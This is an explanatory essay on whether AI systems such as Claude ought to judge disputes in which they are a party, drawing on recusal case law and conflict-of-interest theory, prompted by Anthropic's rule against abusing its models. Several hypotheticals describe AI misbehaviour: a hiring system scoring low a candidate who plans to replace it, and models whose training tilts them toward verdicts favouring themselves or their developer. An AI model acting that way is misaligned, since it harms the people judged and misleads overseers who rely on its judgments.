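# Keeping AI systems from judging disputes in which they are a party

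## The rule against judging your own case, and how AI systems came under it

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude family of AI models, has forbidden its users to engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The main means of enforcement is Claude's own ability to end the chat. The model that a user has allegedly abused therefore decides whether the abuse took place and acts on that decision. A court would not normally let a person do this, because of the principle *nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "nobody is judge in their own case", which lawyers have long regarded as a basic condition of a fair decision. How far the principle should bind an AI system depends on its purpose and on how such a system behaves when it is a party to a dispute, meaning that its own conduct, treatment or interests are at issue.

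### The ban on abusing models

The ban is one line in Anthropic's long *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who submits inputs to the company's products: people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, the end users of what those businesses build, and customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. The line about models comes last in a list of cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, after items on self-harm, eating disorders, sexual images made without consent, bullying individuals and glorifying cruelty to animals. It is the only item on the list where the injured party, if there is one, is the model. When a user asks Claude for help harassing a neighbour, Claude has to assess what the user wants to do to somebody else.

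Anthropic published the new wording on 8 October and summarized it in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). According to the passages quoted in SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), the company meant the ban only for extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose". The ban does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research on the models.

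These exemptions seem sensible, but most of them depend on why the user is doing something, which a message does not always show. A researcher who sends two hundred insults to measure the model's reaction may leave much the same transcript as a person who does it for fun. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has not set a precise threshold for when repetition becomes cruelty. If the rule were a fixed number of insults, it would hardly matter who applied it. Deciding what is "needless" takes much more judgment, and here that judgment is made by the target model, the one at which the alleged misuse was directed.

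It is less clear what can happen to a user beyond the loss of a chat. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observed that the wording on model abuse does not mention banning anyone, and Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. However, the general terms at the head of the policy say that if Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, and the policy makes no exception for model abuse. Anthropic's Safeguards Team, which monitors for violations and enforces the policy, would make that decision, not the chat-ending tool.

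That second route may be the only one outside Anthropic's own apps. The ban also covers other companies' products that use Claude, but Anthropic describes the power to end chats as a feature of its chat service, Claude.ai, and its programming tool, Claude Code. A user who torments Claude through another company's customer-service bot breaks the same rule, and going by the announcement, Claude can't end the chat there.

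### How Claude ends a chat

Anthropic introduced the power to end conversations on 15 August 2025, more than a year before the ban, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat apps. The main motive was exploratory work on AI welfare, the question of whether a model has experiences or interests that can go well or badly for it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The company did not know the answer and was looking for easy precautions in case it was yes. Anthropic still calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" in the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have.

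The decision drew on tests Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4, which examined the model's preferences, both as the model reported them and as its behaviour revealed them. Claude strongly preferred not to carry out harmful tasks, such as producing sexual content about minors or supplying information for acts of terror. It showed what the company called apparent distress when real users pressed for such content, and it tended to end simulated conversations when it could. It mostly behaved in these ways when a user persisted after it had refused several times and tried to redirect the conversation.

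Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, makes the fair point that this is a pattern in outputs, and that whether Claude feels anything is a separate question. For the question of who should judge, however, the pattern matters even if Claude feels nothing. It is evidence that the model leans towards one of the two outcomes open to it, namely leaving. (The examples Anthropic gave concern harmful requests more than plain insults, so the leaning may be weaker or stronger where the only complaint is cruelty to Claude.)

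Anthropic's instructions allow Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, when repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Claude must not end a conversation, however bad it gets, if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or other people. A person in crisis may well be abusive, and Anthropic puts that person's safety ahead of any benefit to the model from leaving.

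Once Claude has ended a chat, the user cannot send new messages in it. A screenshot that Anthropic published shows a notice that Claude has ended the chat, above buttons for starting a new chat and giving feedback. The user's other conversations stay open, and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that users don't lose long-running work. A user who thinks Claude was wrong to end the chat can say so with the feedback button, but Anthropic does not offer to reopen the chat in response.

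Closing a chat therefore does little to stop someone determined to insult Claude, who can resume within seconds. A person Claude misjudged also loses very little, and it is debatable whether closing a chat counts as a punishment at all.

Nobody outside the company knows how often Claude ends conversations. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. Goa reported that the company released no usage figures, either then or with the new policy, so the prediction can't be checked. This is a little odd, because the company does count its account bans. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million of them for July to December 2025, across violations of all its policies and terms. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's failed attempt to provoke Claude into ending a chat. That single attempt is consistent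 with a high threshold, but to estimate what share of the ended chats Claude was wrong to end, someone would have to read a sample of them.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was breaking off conversations before Claude did. In early 2023 it did so when exchanges turned hostile or strayed onto certain subjects, and the user had to open a new topic to continue. There is little public information about similar tools in other companies' current assistants. Anthropic's addition in 2026 was a written rule about how users may treat the model, with the model as its main enforcer.

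### Where the maxim comes from

A Roman imperial decree of 376 AD barred people from deciding their own cases or interpreting the law for themselves. The *Digest*, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, includes the jurist Julian's remark that it is unfair for anyone to judge their own affairs. English lawyers adopted the idea, and in the early seventeenth century the judge Edward Coke phrased it as a maxim and used it against some powerful people. He told the king, for example, that the king could not personally judge his own disputes with subjects.

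Coke's best-known use of the maxim is in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham had a medical degree from Cambridge and practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians, which controlled medical practice in the city under a royal charter that Parliament had confirmed. The College's officers examined Bonham, found his answers inadequate and fined him. When he carried on practising, they had him jailed. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. One of Coke's reasons was that half of the fines for unlicensed practice went to the College itself. Coke held that its officers could not at once be judges who gave the sentence, ministers (in the old sense of officials who carry out legal orders) who issued the summons, and parties who collected half the money.

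Coke's objection combines two complaints. The first is that the College stood to gain from a finding of guilt, which would have been a problem even if an outside official had served the summons. The second is that the College held every role in the proceeding, so no one else had to agree before Bonham went to prison. That would have been worrying even if all the money had gone to the Crown. The second complaint fits Claude's position rather better than the first because Claude collects no fines, although a model with some welfare at stake would also have something to gain.

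The case is also famous for the bolder claim that courts could treat an Act of Parliament as void under the common law if it went against "common right and reason". That claim did not last in England. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, wrote that if Parliament clearly orders something unreasonable, no court can stop it. The rule against judging your own case survived, and courts insist on it unless the legislature has plainly decided otherwise.

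Coke took it as given that an interested judge is a bad one. John Locke, the English philosopher, tried to explain why in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagines people living without any government, where everyone has the right to punish those who break the natural law because there is nobody else to do it. He then considers the objection that this makes people judges in their own cases, and that they will judge badly. Self-love will make them partial to themselves and their friends, and ill nature, passion and revenge will carry them too far in punishing others. Locke accepts the objection and makes it one of his main reasons for having a government, which can supply a known judge with no side in the quarrel. He also uses it against absolute monarchy, since monarchs are only human and judge their own cases with nobody above them.

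Locke describes two mistakes people make when they judge their own case. Self-love leads them to find an offence where there was none or to overlook their own part in the quarrel, and passion leads them to punish too heavily even when the verdict is right. Anthropic's tool limits the second mistake, because the most Claude can do with it is close one conversation, however strongly it might react to an insult. Nothing in the design similarly limits mistakes about whether the user was being cruel in the first place.

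Locke's premises are claims about human psychology. A language model might lack self-love and anger, or it might have learned from human writing to behave as if it had them, and only experiments on models can settle which.

### What the target model does

Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. Developers train such a program on an enormous body of writing, then train it further so that its continuations are the replies of a helpful assistant. By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools and let its output set off actions, such as running a program, sending an email or locking a conversation. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the software around it carries the command out.

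Developers also use large language models to score or classify text or conduct. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It might, for example, receive a transcript and a description of what counts as harassment, and return a verdict. LLM judges are cheap and fast, and are now commonly used to test other models and to screen what users write. The judge usually reads an exchange between others. When Claude considers whether a user has been needlessly cruel to it, it does the same kind of classifying, but it wrote one side of the transcript and the remarks were aimed at it.

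Enforcing any rule takes three kinds of work: investigating what happened, deciding whether it broke the rule and what should follow, and carrying out the decision. Whoever makes the decision is called the adjudicator. In a criminal case, the police, the court and the prison service do these jobs, and each can refuse to act on bad work by the one before.

When Claude ends a chat for abuse, it investigates, adjudicates and enforces. It investigates by reading the conversation and perhaps asking the user what they are trying to do. It has no colleague to consult and, in most cases, little evidence from outside the chat. Because the tool is a last resort, Claude must then judge its own conduct as well as the user's insults, and conclude that it really tried to redirect the user and failed. A clumsy or preachy reply from Claude may have made a frustrated user angrier, and Claude itself assesses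 whether it did. Finally, it issues the command that closes the conversation. Anthropic wrote the rule and built the tool, and it can change either, but no one at the company has to approve the individual decision.

Anthropic requires more safeguards when Claude is used to judge other people's disputes than when Claude closes a user's chat. Under the Usage Policy, a customer who uses Claude to decide or recommend the outcome of a civil, administrative or arbitral matter must have a qualified person review the result, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also learn that AI played a part. The same rules apply to using Claude to suspend a student or discipline a worker. The much lower stakes of closing a chat explain a good deal of the difference, because the user can open another at once, while a suspended student cannot simply enrol again. Lower stakes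 would not explain the difference if Anthropic suspended a user's account based on Claude's judgment alone.

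## What disqualifies a judge, and when an AI system meets the test

Recusal is when a judge steps aside from a case because they have a stake in it, played an earlier part in it, or appear biased. English and American courts have been working out when it is required since the middle of the nineteenth century. Their rulings apply to courts and public bodies, not to a company that closes a user's chat. But much of their reasoning about what makes someone unfit to decide carries over to AI systems, because the courts usually reached their answers without determining what the judge thought or felt.

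### Money

In 1831 a solicitor named William Dimes bought the manor of Rickmansworth, and with it a claim to some land along the Grand Junction Canal. After a court gave him possession of the land, he put a bar across the canal and threw in a large quantity of bricks. The canal company got an order against him from the Vice-Chancellor, a senior judge, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld it on appeal. Dimes did not know that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares in the company. In its 1852 *William Dimes* judgment, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this interest disqualified Cottenham and reversed his decree.

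Nobody accused Cottenham of dishonesty. One of the law lords said that the shares could not have influenced him in the remotest degree, and Cottenham had apparently forgotten that he owned them. The English judge Stephen Sedley, in the London Review of Books' *When should a judge not be a judge*, stresses that any financial interest disqualifies a judge, however small. Dimes gained nothing from the ruling, because the Vice-Chancellor owned no shares and his original order stood.

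A language model owns no shares either, so on a literal reading this ground never applies to the model, though it does apply to the company behind it. If a subscriber disputes a bill and the developer's own model decides the dispute, the developer keeps the money whenever the model rejects the complaint. The question is then whether the developer's interest can affect the verdict of a model that has no money of its own, and some American cases about village mayors help answer it.

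During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor offences from anywhere in their county without a jury. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing liquor and ordered him to prison until he paid. Pugh received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Over about seven months, such cases earned him $696 on top of his salary and brought the village several thousand dollars. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the system, Pugh replied that he would carry on "the Liquor Court" only if the village needed the money.

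In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The justices accepted that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment. Their test was whether the arrangement might tempt an ordinary person sitting as judge to convict without enough proof, or "not to hold the balance nice, clear and true". A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court upheld another Ohio mayor's conviction of a liquor offender. That mayor earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and the justices thought his connection with the city's finances was too remote to presume bias.

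The contrast between the two mayors applies well to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a person or program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If a developer gave a moderation model a point for each violation it found, the model would be in Pugh's position, with points instead of the $12. Training would push it towards finding violations whether or not points mean anything to it. If a correct acquittal earned the same point as a correct conviction, the model would be more like the mayor in *Dugan*. Outsiders usually can't tell which scheme a developer used, because developers seldom publish their scoring in that much detail.

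In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) the mayor made no personal profit. He fined Ward $50 for each of two traffic offences, and the money went to the village. Income from his court made up between 37 and 51 percent of the village's revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. The US Supreme Court held that a mayor responsible for the village's finances might be tempted to maintain that income. The state argued that Ward could have had a completely new trial in a higher court, but the majority held that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. Justice White, who would have looked for unfairness case by case, dissented because he was not willing to assume that mayors would generally disregard their oaths.

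A model that settles its developer's disputes is in much the same position as this mayor, since any gain goes to the institution it serves. The comparison is weaker in that the mayor knew the village's budget and had to account for it, while a model may have no information about its developer's finances. But a developer could easily change that by adding a line to the model's instructions about keeping refunds low.

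The justices in *Ward* did not object to a mayor accepting a voluntary guilty plea, because he would have no dispute to decide. Similarly, Claude doesn't need an independent judge to end a chat when the user asks it to.

A judge's stake can also lie in the rule that the case will establish. In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a justice of the Alabama Supreme Court should not have sat in a case against an insurer. He had cast the deciding vote to uphold $3.5 million in punitive damages for the insurer's bad-faith refusal to pay a claim. He was also the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit in the lower courts, and his vote strengthened his position in it. That suit later settled, and he received $30,000. The Court did not have to decide whether the lawsuit had actually influenced him, as it recalled in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). His colleagues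 on the Alabama court might have been entitled to a little money from a class action he had brought, but that interest was too slight to disqualify them.

An AI system could be in the same position as the Alabama justice. If several developers asked Claude to decide how much abuse a chatbot must tolerate before it may end a conversation, and then adopted its answer for all their models, including Claude, it would have helped write the rule for its own treatment. If Claude ruled only on one user of another company's chatbot, its connection with the outcome would be about as slight as that of the justice's colleagues.

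### Causes and associations

British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London in October 1998 on Spanish warrants alleging torture and other crimes. On 25 November the law lords held, by three votes to two, that he had no immunity as a former head of state. The human rights organization Amnesty International had joined the case with permission and argued for that result. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chair of Amnesty International Charity Limited, which ran the organization's charitable work. He was not a member of Amnesty and did not help make its policy.

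A new panel set the decision aside. The House of Lords (1999) explained that a judge who is a party to the case, or has a financial interest in it, is automatically disqualified, whether or not bias was likely. The panel extended this rule to a judge who is involved with a party in promoting the cause at issue. Lord Goff described Amnesty and its companies as, in practical terms, "one organisation". He added that the result did not depend on whether Hoffmann held any view about Pinochet's extradition.

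The panel also tried to limit the ruling's reach, saying that judges could still hear cases about charities they supported. The critical facts were that Amnesty was a party, that it had joined to argue for a particular result, and that Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity with the same aim. Sedley called the judgment "still controversial". If supporting a good cause made every judge a partisan, he wrote, it would be hard to find a competent court for any controversial case.

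Claude's connection with Anthropic is much closer than Hoffmann's with Amnesty. Anthropic made Claude, wrote the document that describes its values, and can retrain or retire it. If Anthropic is a party, for example because a user complains that the company wrongly closed an account, Claude would very likely fail the *Pinochet* test. In a dispute between two outsiders, the general values that Anthropic trained into Claude should not disqualify it, just as a dislike of cruelty does not disqualify a human judge.

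It is harder to decide whether Claude should judge complaints about the abuse of models. The ban on such abuse exists at least partly to protect models, so Claude belongs to the group it is meant to benefit. Membership of such a group is a poor reason for recusal. In 1974 the defendants in an American race discrimination case asked Judge Leon Higginbotham, who was Black, to step aside. He refused, pointing out that every judge has a race. By the same reasoning, being an AI model should not disqualify Claude from deciding whether somebody abused another company's model. There is a stronger objection to Claude judging abuse in its own chats, because Claude was the target.

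### When bias is too likely

The *Caperton* case began when a West Virginia jury ordered the A. T. Massey Coal Company to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Massey was expected to appeal, and its chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear the appeal. This was three times what Benjamin's own campaign committee spent. Benjamin won and refused three times to step aside from the case. The court twice reversed the verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority both times.

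Benjamin had no financial stake in the appeal, and there was no evidence of a bargain with Blankenship. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside because the probability of bias was too high. When Blankenship already had a stake in the case and could foresee that Benjamin would hear it, he had played a disproportionate part in choosing him as a judge.

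Benjamin had examined his own motives at length and found nothing improper, and the majority did not question his sincerity. They were concerned that a judge may misread his own motives and that nobody else can easily check them. They therefore relied on an objective test of whether an interest creates too great a risk of bias "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". Chief Justice Roberts objected in his dissent that judges would not know how to apply such a vague standard, and he listed forty questions that the majority had left open.

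A developer has far more influence over its model than Blankenship had over Benjamin. It selects the model, trains it and writes its instructions. When a developer uses its own model to judge its disputes with users, it in effect chooses the judge in its own case, and the users have no part in the choice.

The majority's doubts about introspection apply to models too. If a user asks Claude whether it ended the chat fairly, Claude can give a thoughtful, sincere-sounding answer, but that answer is weak evidence because it comes from the model whose judgment is in question. The blogger elmerdata makes a similar point in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, arguing that letting a model announce its own conflicts relies on its honesty exactly where people are unsure of it.

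"Human weakness" is harder to apply to models. Courts have a lot of shared experience of how gratitude and resentment affect people, but nobody has comparable experience of models. We can't even assume which way a model would lean. Sedley warns that a judge who is anxious not to show favour may overcompensate and lose his impartiality that way. Similarly, a model that has learned to play down its own interests might tolerate abuse that it would have stopped if it were aimed at someone else.

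### How the decision looks to a fair observer

In the late 1980s Westminster City Council in London, under its leader Dame Shirley Porter, set out to sell more council homes in eight marginal wards because it believed owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative. The council's auditor, John Magill, found that wilful misconduct by Porter and five others had cost the council about £31 million, according to the House of Lords' *Porter v Magill* (2001). Porter complained, among other things, that Magill had made himself look biased by giving a press conference during his investigation, according to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*.

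The law lords rejected this complaint, but they used the case to settle the English test for apparent bias. A decision-maker fails it if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, even without proof of actual bias.

The House of Lords soon applied this test to a routine practice in *Lawal v. Northern Spirit Ltd* (2003). Some senior barristers sat part-time as judges in employment appeals, alongside lay members with no legal training, and on other days argued cases before the same members. A lay member might unconsciously give extra weight to the arguments of someone they had learned to trust as a judge, though nobody alleged that any particular member was biased. The law lords called the public's perception of unconscious bias "the key" and held that the practice should stop. They also wrote that the imagined observer should be neither complacent nor unduly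 suspicious.

Under a similar rule, Section 455 of Title 28 of the United States Code, US federal judges must step aside from any case in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The section also lists specific grounds, such as a financial interest in a party, however small, and personal knowledge of disputed facts. The personal knowledge ground seems to apply to Claude when it judges an exchange it took part in, but the problem is less serious than for a human witness because Claude's knowledge of the exchange is normally all in the transcript, which somebody else could read.

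A fair-minded, informed observer of Claude's decision to end an abusive chat would know that Claude tended to leave such conversations in Anthropic's tests, that its instructions make leaving a last resort, and that the user can start a new chat immediately. If the user had sent a hundred vicious messages for no reason, the observer would probably not worry, because almost anyone would reach the same verdict. The observer would have more reason to worry if the user had become sarcastic after three useless answers, because Claude's tendency to leave could plausibly decide the matter, and Claude would also be judging whether its own answers had provoked the user.

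Anthropic could reply that users accept the arrangement when they accept its terms, just as parties to a court case can waive an objection to a judge. But in *Pinochet* the House of Lords said that a person who waives an objection must act freely and with full knowledge of the facts. Probably few people who click through the terms of a chat service know that the model will judge complaints about its own treatment.

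### What a conflict of interest is

A decider has a conflict of interest when its own interest could distort a judgment it owes to others, whether or not it does. This follows two well-known definitions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about medicine in 1993, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The philosopher Michael Davis requires a relationship in which someone has to exercise judgment on another's behalf, and an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable than normal.

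On both accounts, the situation itself creates the conflict. A doctor who owns part of a testing laboratory has a conflict of interest when deciding which patients to send there, even if every referral is correct. There may be nothing wrong with owning the laboratory either. Thompson argues that it makes sense to have rules about the circumstances because outsiders can't reliably see a doctor's motives.

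Bias is an actual tilt in judgment, and it can exist without a conflict of interest. An LLM judge that gives higher marks to longer essays is biased, but it doesn't usually stand to gain from long essays. Error is getting the answer wrong, which can happen to a judge with no stake and no bias. Partisanship is openly taking a side. A defence lawyer is partisan but may have no conflict of interest, because the lawyer doesn't owe the prosecution impartial judgment. The lawyer would have a conflict if they also represented the prosecution's chief witness.

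These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer might reduce a bias towards long essays by retraining the model, and more evidence can correct some errors. A conflict of interest remains even after a correct decision, so the usual remedies are to remove the interest or find another judge.

### Which "self" may not judge

To apply any of this to a language model, we have to decide who the judge is. Lord Cottenham was one man with one set of shares, but with a language model there are at least four candidates.

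The narrowest way to define the judge is as one running instance, which is the model operating in a single conversation. Many instances run at the same time with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so one could treat all copies of those weights as a single judge. A wider definition would include the whole model family. The various Claude models have different weights, but the same company trained them and wanted them to have broadly the same character. Finally, one could include the developer and everything it makes.

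Courts have not needed a general theory of what a self is. In *Pinochet* and *Dimes*, the judges looked at whether the interest reached the person who decided. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted in *Pinochet* that Hoffmann, the charity and Amnesty's executive committee were separate people in law, but still held that Hoffmann's association with them disqualified him. In *Dimes*, the law lords held that the Vice-Chancellor was subordinate to the Lord Chancellor, Cottenham, but did not depend on him, so Cottenham's shares did not invalidate the Vice-Chancellor's order.

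The same approach works reasonably well for AI. One should first identify what could distort the judgment, then treat everything that shares that source of distortion as the same "self". What counts as the "self" may therefore change from one dispute to the next.

A long run of insults from a user may distort a model's judgment, because the model computes each reply from all the text so far. Under a related rule in American courts, a judge whom a defendant has vilified should leave the contempt trial to a colleague. A fresh copy of the model could likewise read the transcript as an outsider. But if training has made the model prone to classify messages as cruel towards Claude, the fresh copy will share that tendency because it has the same weights.

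**A model ruling on a complaint about its own mistake.** Suppose an airline uses Claude for customer service, Claude gives a passenger the wrong refund rules, and the airline has Claude decide the passenger's complaint. A fresh instance has no memory of the first conversation and no obvious stake in defending it. It may still repeat the mistake, because the same weights are likely to lead it to accept the same wrong answer. This shared error could occur even if nobody gained from it. The airline, however, has a conflict of interest because it has to pay if the complaint succeeds. That conflict would remain if the airline switched to another company's model and told it to be sparing with refunds. So the "self" can include the business that deploys a model as well as the developer.

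**A sibling model brought in to review.** Suppose a smaller Claude model reviews a larger one's decision to end a chat. The reviewer has different weights, and the user didn't insult it. Sharing a developer should not automatically disqualify it, just as a judge may normally review a decision by another judge of the same court system. If the only question is whether the user was cruel, the sibling could be a real improvement, but only if it doesn't share the first model's leanings, which would need to be measured. If the user's complaint is that Anthropic's product treated them badly, the sibling belongs to the organization under complaint, much as Hoffmann's charity belonged to Amnesty. Sedley distinguishes impartiality, a state of mind, from independence, a state of being. A sibling might judge impartially, but it is not independent of a company that can retrain or replace it.

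elmerdata describes a system that interviews job candidates, interprets and scores their answers, and recommends whom to hire. Most of these decisions don't affect the system's own future, but a conflict of interest arises when the job involves buying AI models, choosing vendors or managing the team that owns the system. The system might then give a low score to a candidate who plans to replace it.

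The single instance has the least at stake here, because its work ends with the interview in any case. The decision could affect whether the model stays in use and whether its developer keeps earning income from it. Bringing in a fresh copy therefore achieves nothing, and using another model from the same developer is not much better. A competitor's model is not obviously neutral either, since its developer might win the contract if the candidate got the job. elmerdata argues that every available judge may have a conflict in this kind of decision, whereas ordinary recusal works because some judges have none.

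### The argument that a model has no interests

Some people would reject most of this at the outset, on the ground that a language model has no interests that could conflict with its duties. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An adjudicator has a conflict of interest only if it has an interest in the outcome.
2. Only something that can be better or worse off, or that wants something, has interests.
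3. A language model can't be better or worse off, and it doesn't want anything.
4. Therefore, a language model can't have a conflict of interest.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the argument fits how people treat simpler machines. Nobody thinks a breathalyser is disqualified from testing a driver who swore at it. One could even say that a model is the ideal judge of an insult, because an insult can't hurt it.

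The sceptic's argument is weaker in what it takes "interest" to mean than in its claim that models have no welfare or wants. That claim is the more obvious one to dispute, and Anthropic cannot rely on it because the company regards Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. But the sceptic may be right about it, and the question of who should judge should not have to wait for a settled theory of consciousness.

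Under the law on recusal, an interest can disqualify a judge who does not feel it. Cottenham had forgotten his shares, and the ruling against Hoffmann did not depend on his wanting anything from the case. Both were still people capable of caring, and Cottenham's shares would have made him richer whether he remembered them or not. But Davis uses "interest" more broadly, for any influence, loyalty or other feature of a situation that tends to make someone's judgment less reliable while leaving them competent. A judge without welfare could have an interest in this sense.

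Training can produce such an influence. If a model's scores in training depended on keeping customers, it might come to favour verdicts that keep customers, without any feeling about the outcome. elmerdata makes this argument about the interviewing AI, whose conflict "sits in the structure rather than in the psychology". Whether the argument applies to a particular system depends on what its training actually rewarded, and the fact that developers generally like their products to be used isn't enough to establish that.

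The sceptic can still reasonably reply that if there is nobody in the system to benefit, training has produced a bias, like a shop scale that reads heavy. The remedy would then be to recalibrate it, and talk of recusal would add nothing. But the shopkeeper owns the scale, earns more when it reads heavy, and would also be the one recalibrating it. The shopkeeper therefore has a conflict of interest even though the scale has none, and customers would be right to want someone else to check it.

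Developers can be in the shopkeeper's position. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that companies may steer AI agents to serve the companies' interests at users' expense, and that companies are not currently required to disclose such conflicts. One of their examples is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy products from other websites for a shopper. Amazon benefits from keeping the shopper in its app and collecting data on each purchase, and it does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. A shopper can therefore have reason to worry about a conflict of interest even if the agent has no desires of its own, though this doesn't prove that the agent gives anyone bad advice.

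Anthropic's commercial interest is less clear when a user abuses Claude than in a billing dispute, where the company plainly gains if the customer loses. Ending an abusive chat saves some computing costs and fits the company's public position on model welfare, but it may annoy a paying customer.

The test of apparent bias is another difficulty for the sceptic. The test is whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that the decision was biased, and the observer can decide that without knowing whether the judge has feelings. An observer who learned that training had rewarded a model for rejecting complaints would have good reason to distrust its rejections, even if certain that the model was not conscious.

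So the "no interests" argument fails as a general defence of letting models judge their own cases. At most it shows that the model is not the one who gains. The majority in *Caperton* wanted objective rules partly because a judge's motives are private and hard to examine. Models are easier to test for bias. A tester can run the same transcript a thousand times, change only whether the insults were aimed at that model or at somebody else, and count how often the verdict changes. If it hardly ever changed under realistic conditions, an informed observer would have much less reason to suspect the model of favouring itself, but would still have to ask what its developer stood to gain.

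## Stopping abuse and punishing it

Testing a model for bias and finding somebody else to judge both take time. The abuse may continue in the meantime, so even a model that is unfit to judge its own case may need some way to respond. How far it may go depends largely on whether the response stops the abuse or punishes the user. A protective measure is an immediate, limited step that stops conduct without punishing it, such as ending one chat. A sanction is a lasting penalty for past conduct, such as suspending an account.

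Stopping abuse and punishing it differ in purpose, duration, reversibility and whether they require a finding of fault. A protective measure is meant to change what happens next. It lasts about as long as the problem does, and someone can easily undo it if it was a mistake. Unlike punishment, it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Suppose a faulty script sends Claude the same vile paragraph four hundred times while the account's owner is asleep. Ending the chat makes sense, but punishing the owner doesn't, because the owner did nothing wrong.

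A company might ban someone for ten years purely to prevent more abuse, and the person would lose as much as if the ban were meant as punishment. Purpose is the easiest of these features to misdescribe, since almost any penalty prevents something. When the purpose is in doubt, it is safer to look at how long the step lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Contempt of court

Contempt of court is the offence of disobeying, disrupting or insulting a court. It is the closest legal parallel to the abuse of a model, because a judge who is cursed by a defendant also has to keep order.

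In 1957 a man named Allen went on trial in Illinois for robbing a bartender of $200 at gunpoint. He insisted on representing himself, argued abusively with the judge and said the judge would be a corpse by lunchtime. The judge warned him, then had him removed and told him he could return if he behaved. Allen came back, disrupted the trial again and missed most of the prosecution's case. He was allowed back for his defence after assuring the judge that he would behave. In *Illinois v. Allen* (1970), the US Supreme Court approved the judge's handling of the trial. It held that a defendant who keeps disrupting his trial after a warning can lose the right to attend it, but regains that right as soon as he is willing to behave.

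Allen's removal was a protective measure. It allowed the trial to continue, lasted until he promised to behave, and did not require convicting him of contempt first.

Courts have worried more about insulted judges punishing abuse than about their stopping it. The US Supreme Court case *Offutt v. United States* (1954) arose from a 14-day abortion trial in Washington, throughout which the judge and the defence lawyer, Offutt, quarrelled. The judge once threatened to have a marshal gag Offutt if he said another word. After the jury left to consider its verdict, the judge found Offutt guilty of contempt on 12 grounds and ordered ten days in custody. An appeals court thought that four of the grounds justified the conviction, but cut the sentence to 48 hours because each man had provoked the other.

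The Supreme Court threw out even the shorter sentence and sent the charges to a different judge. It was concerned that judges may "quite unwittingly identify offense to self with obstruction to law", though it did not think that Offutt had behaved well. Justice Minton dissented because Offutt was plainly guilty and only the size of the penalty remained in question, but Locke expected angry people to go wrong in deciding how much to punish.

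The judge in *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971) did not provoke the defendant. Mayberry, one of three prisoners on trial for a prison breach and holding hostages, called him a "dirty sonofabitch" on the first day and a "stumbling dog" later. By the end, the judge had Mayberry gagged and then moved to another room, where he could listen over a loudspeaker. After the trial, the judge sentenced him to one to two years for each of 11 days of contempt, a total of 11 to 22 years. The US Supreme Court held that another judge should have decided the contempt charges, because nobody "so cruelly slandered" was likely to remain detached enough. The Court recounted in a later case that a different judge then retried those charges.

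The justices also wrote that "A judge cannot be driven out of a case". The Pennsylvania judge could properly have held Mayberry in contempt or removed him at the moment of each outburst. Chief Justice Burger thought removal was the more effective remedy and might even have helped Mayberry, since the jury would have seen one outburst instead of 11. It seems right that models should also keep their power to respond when insulted, since otherwise abusers could remove that protection just by being abusive.

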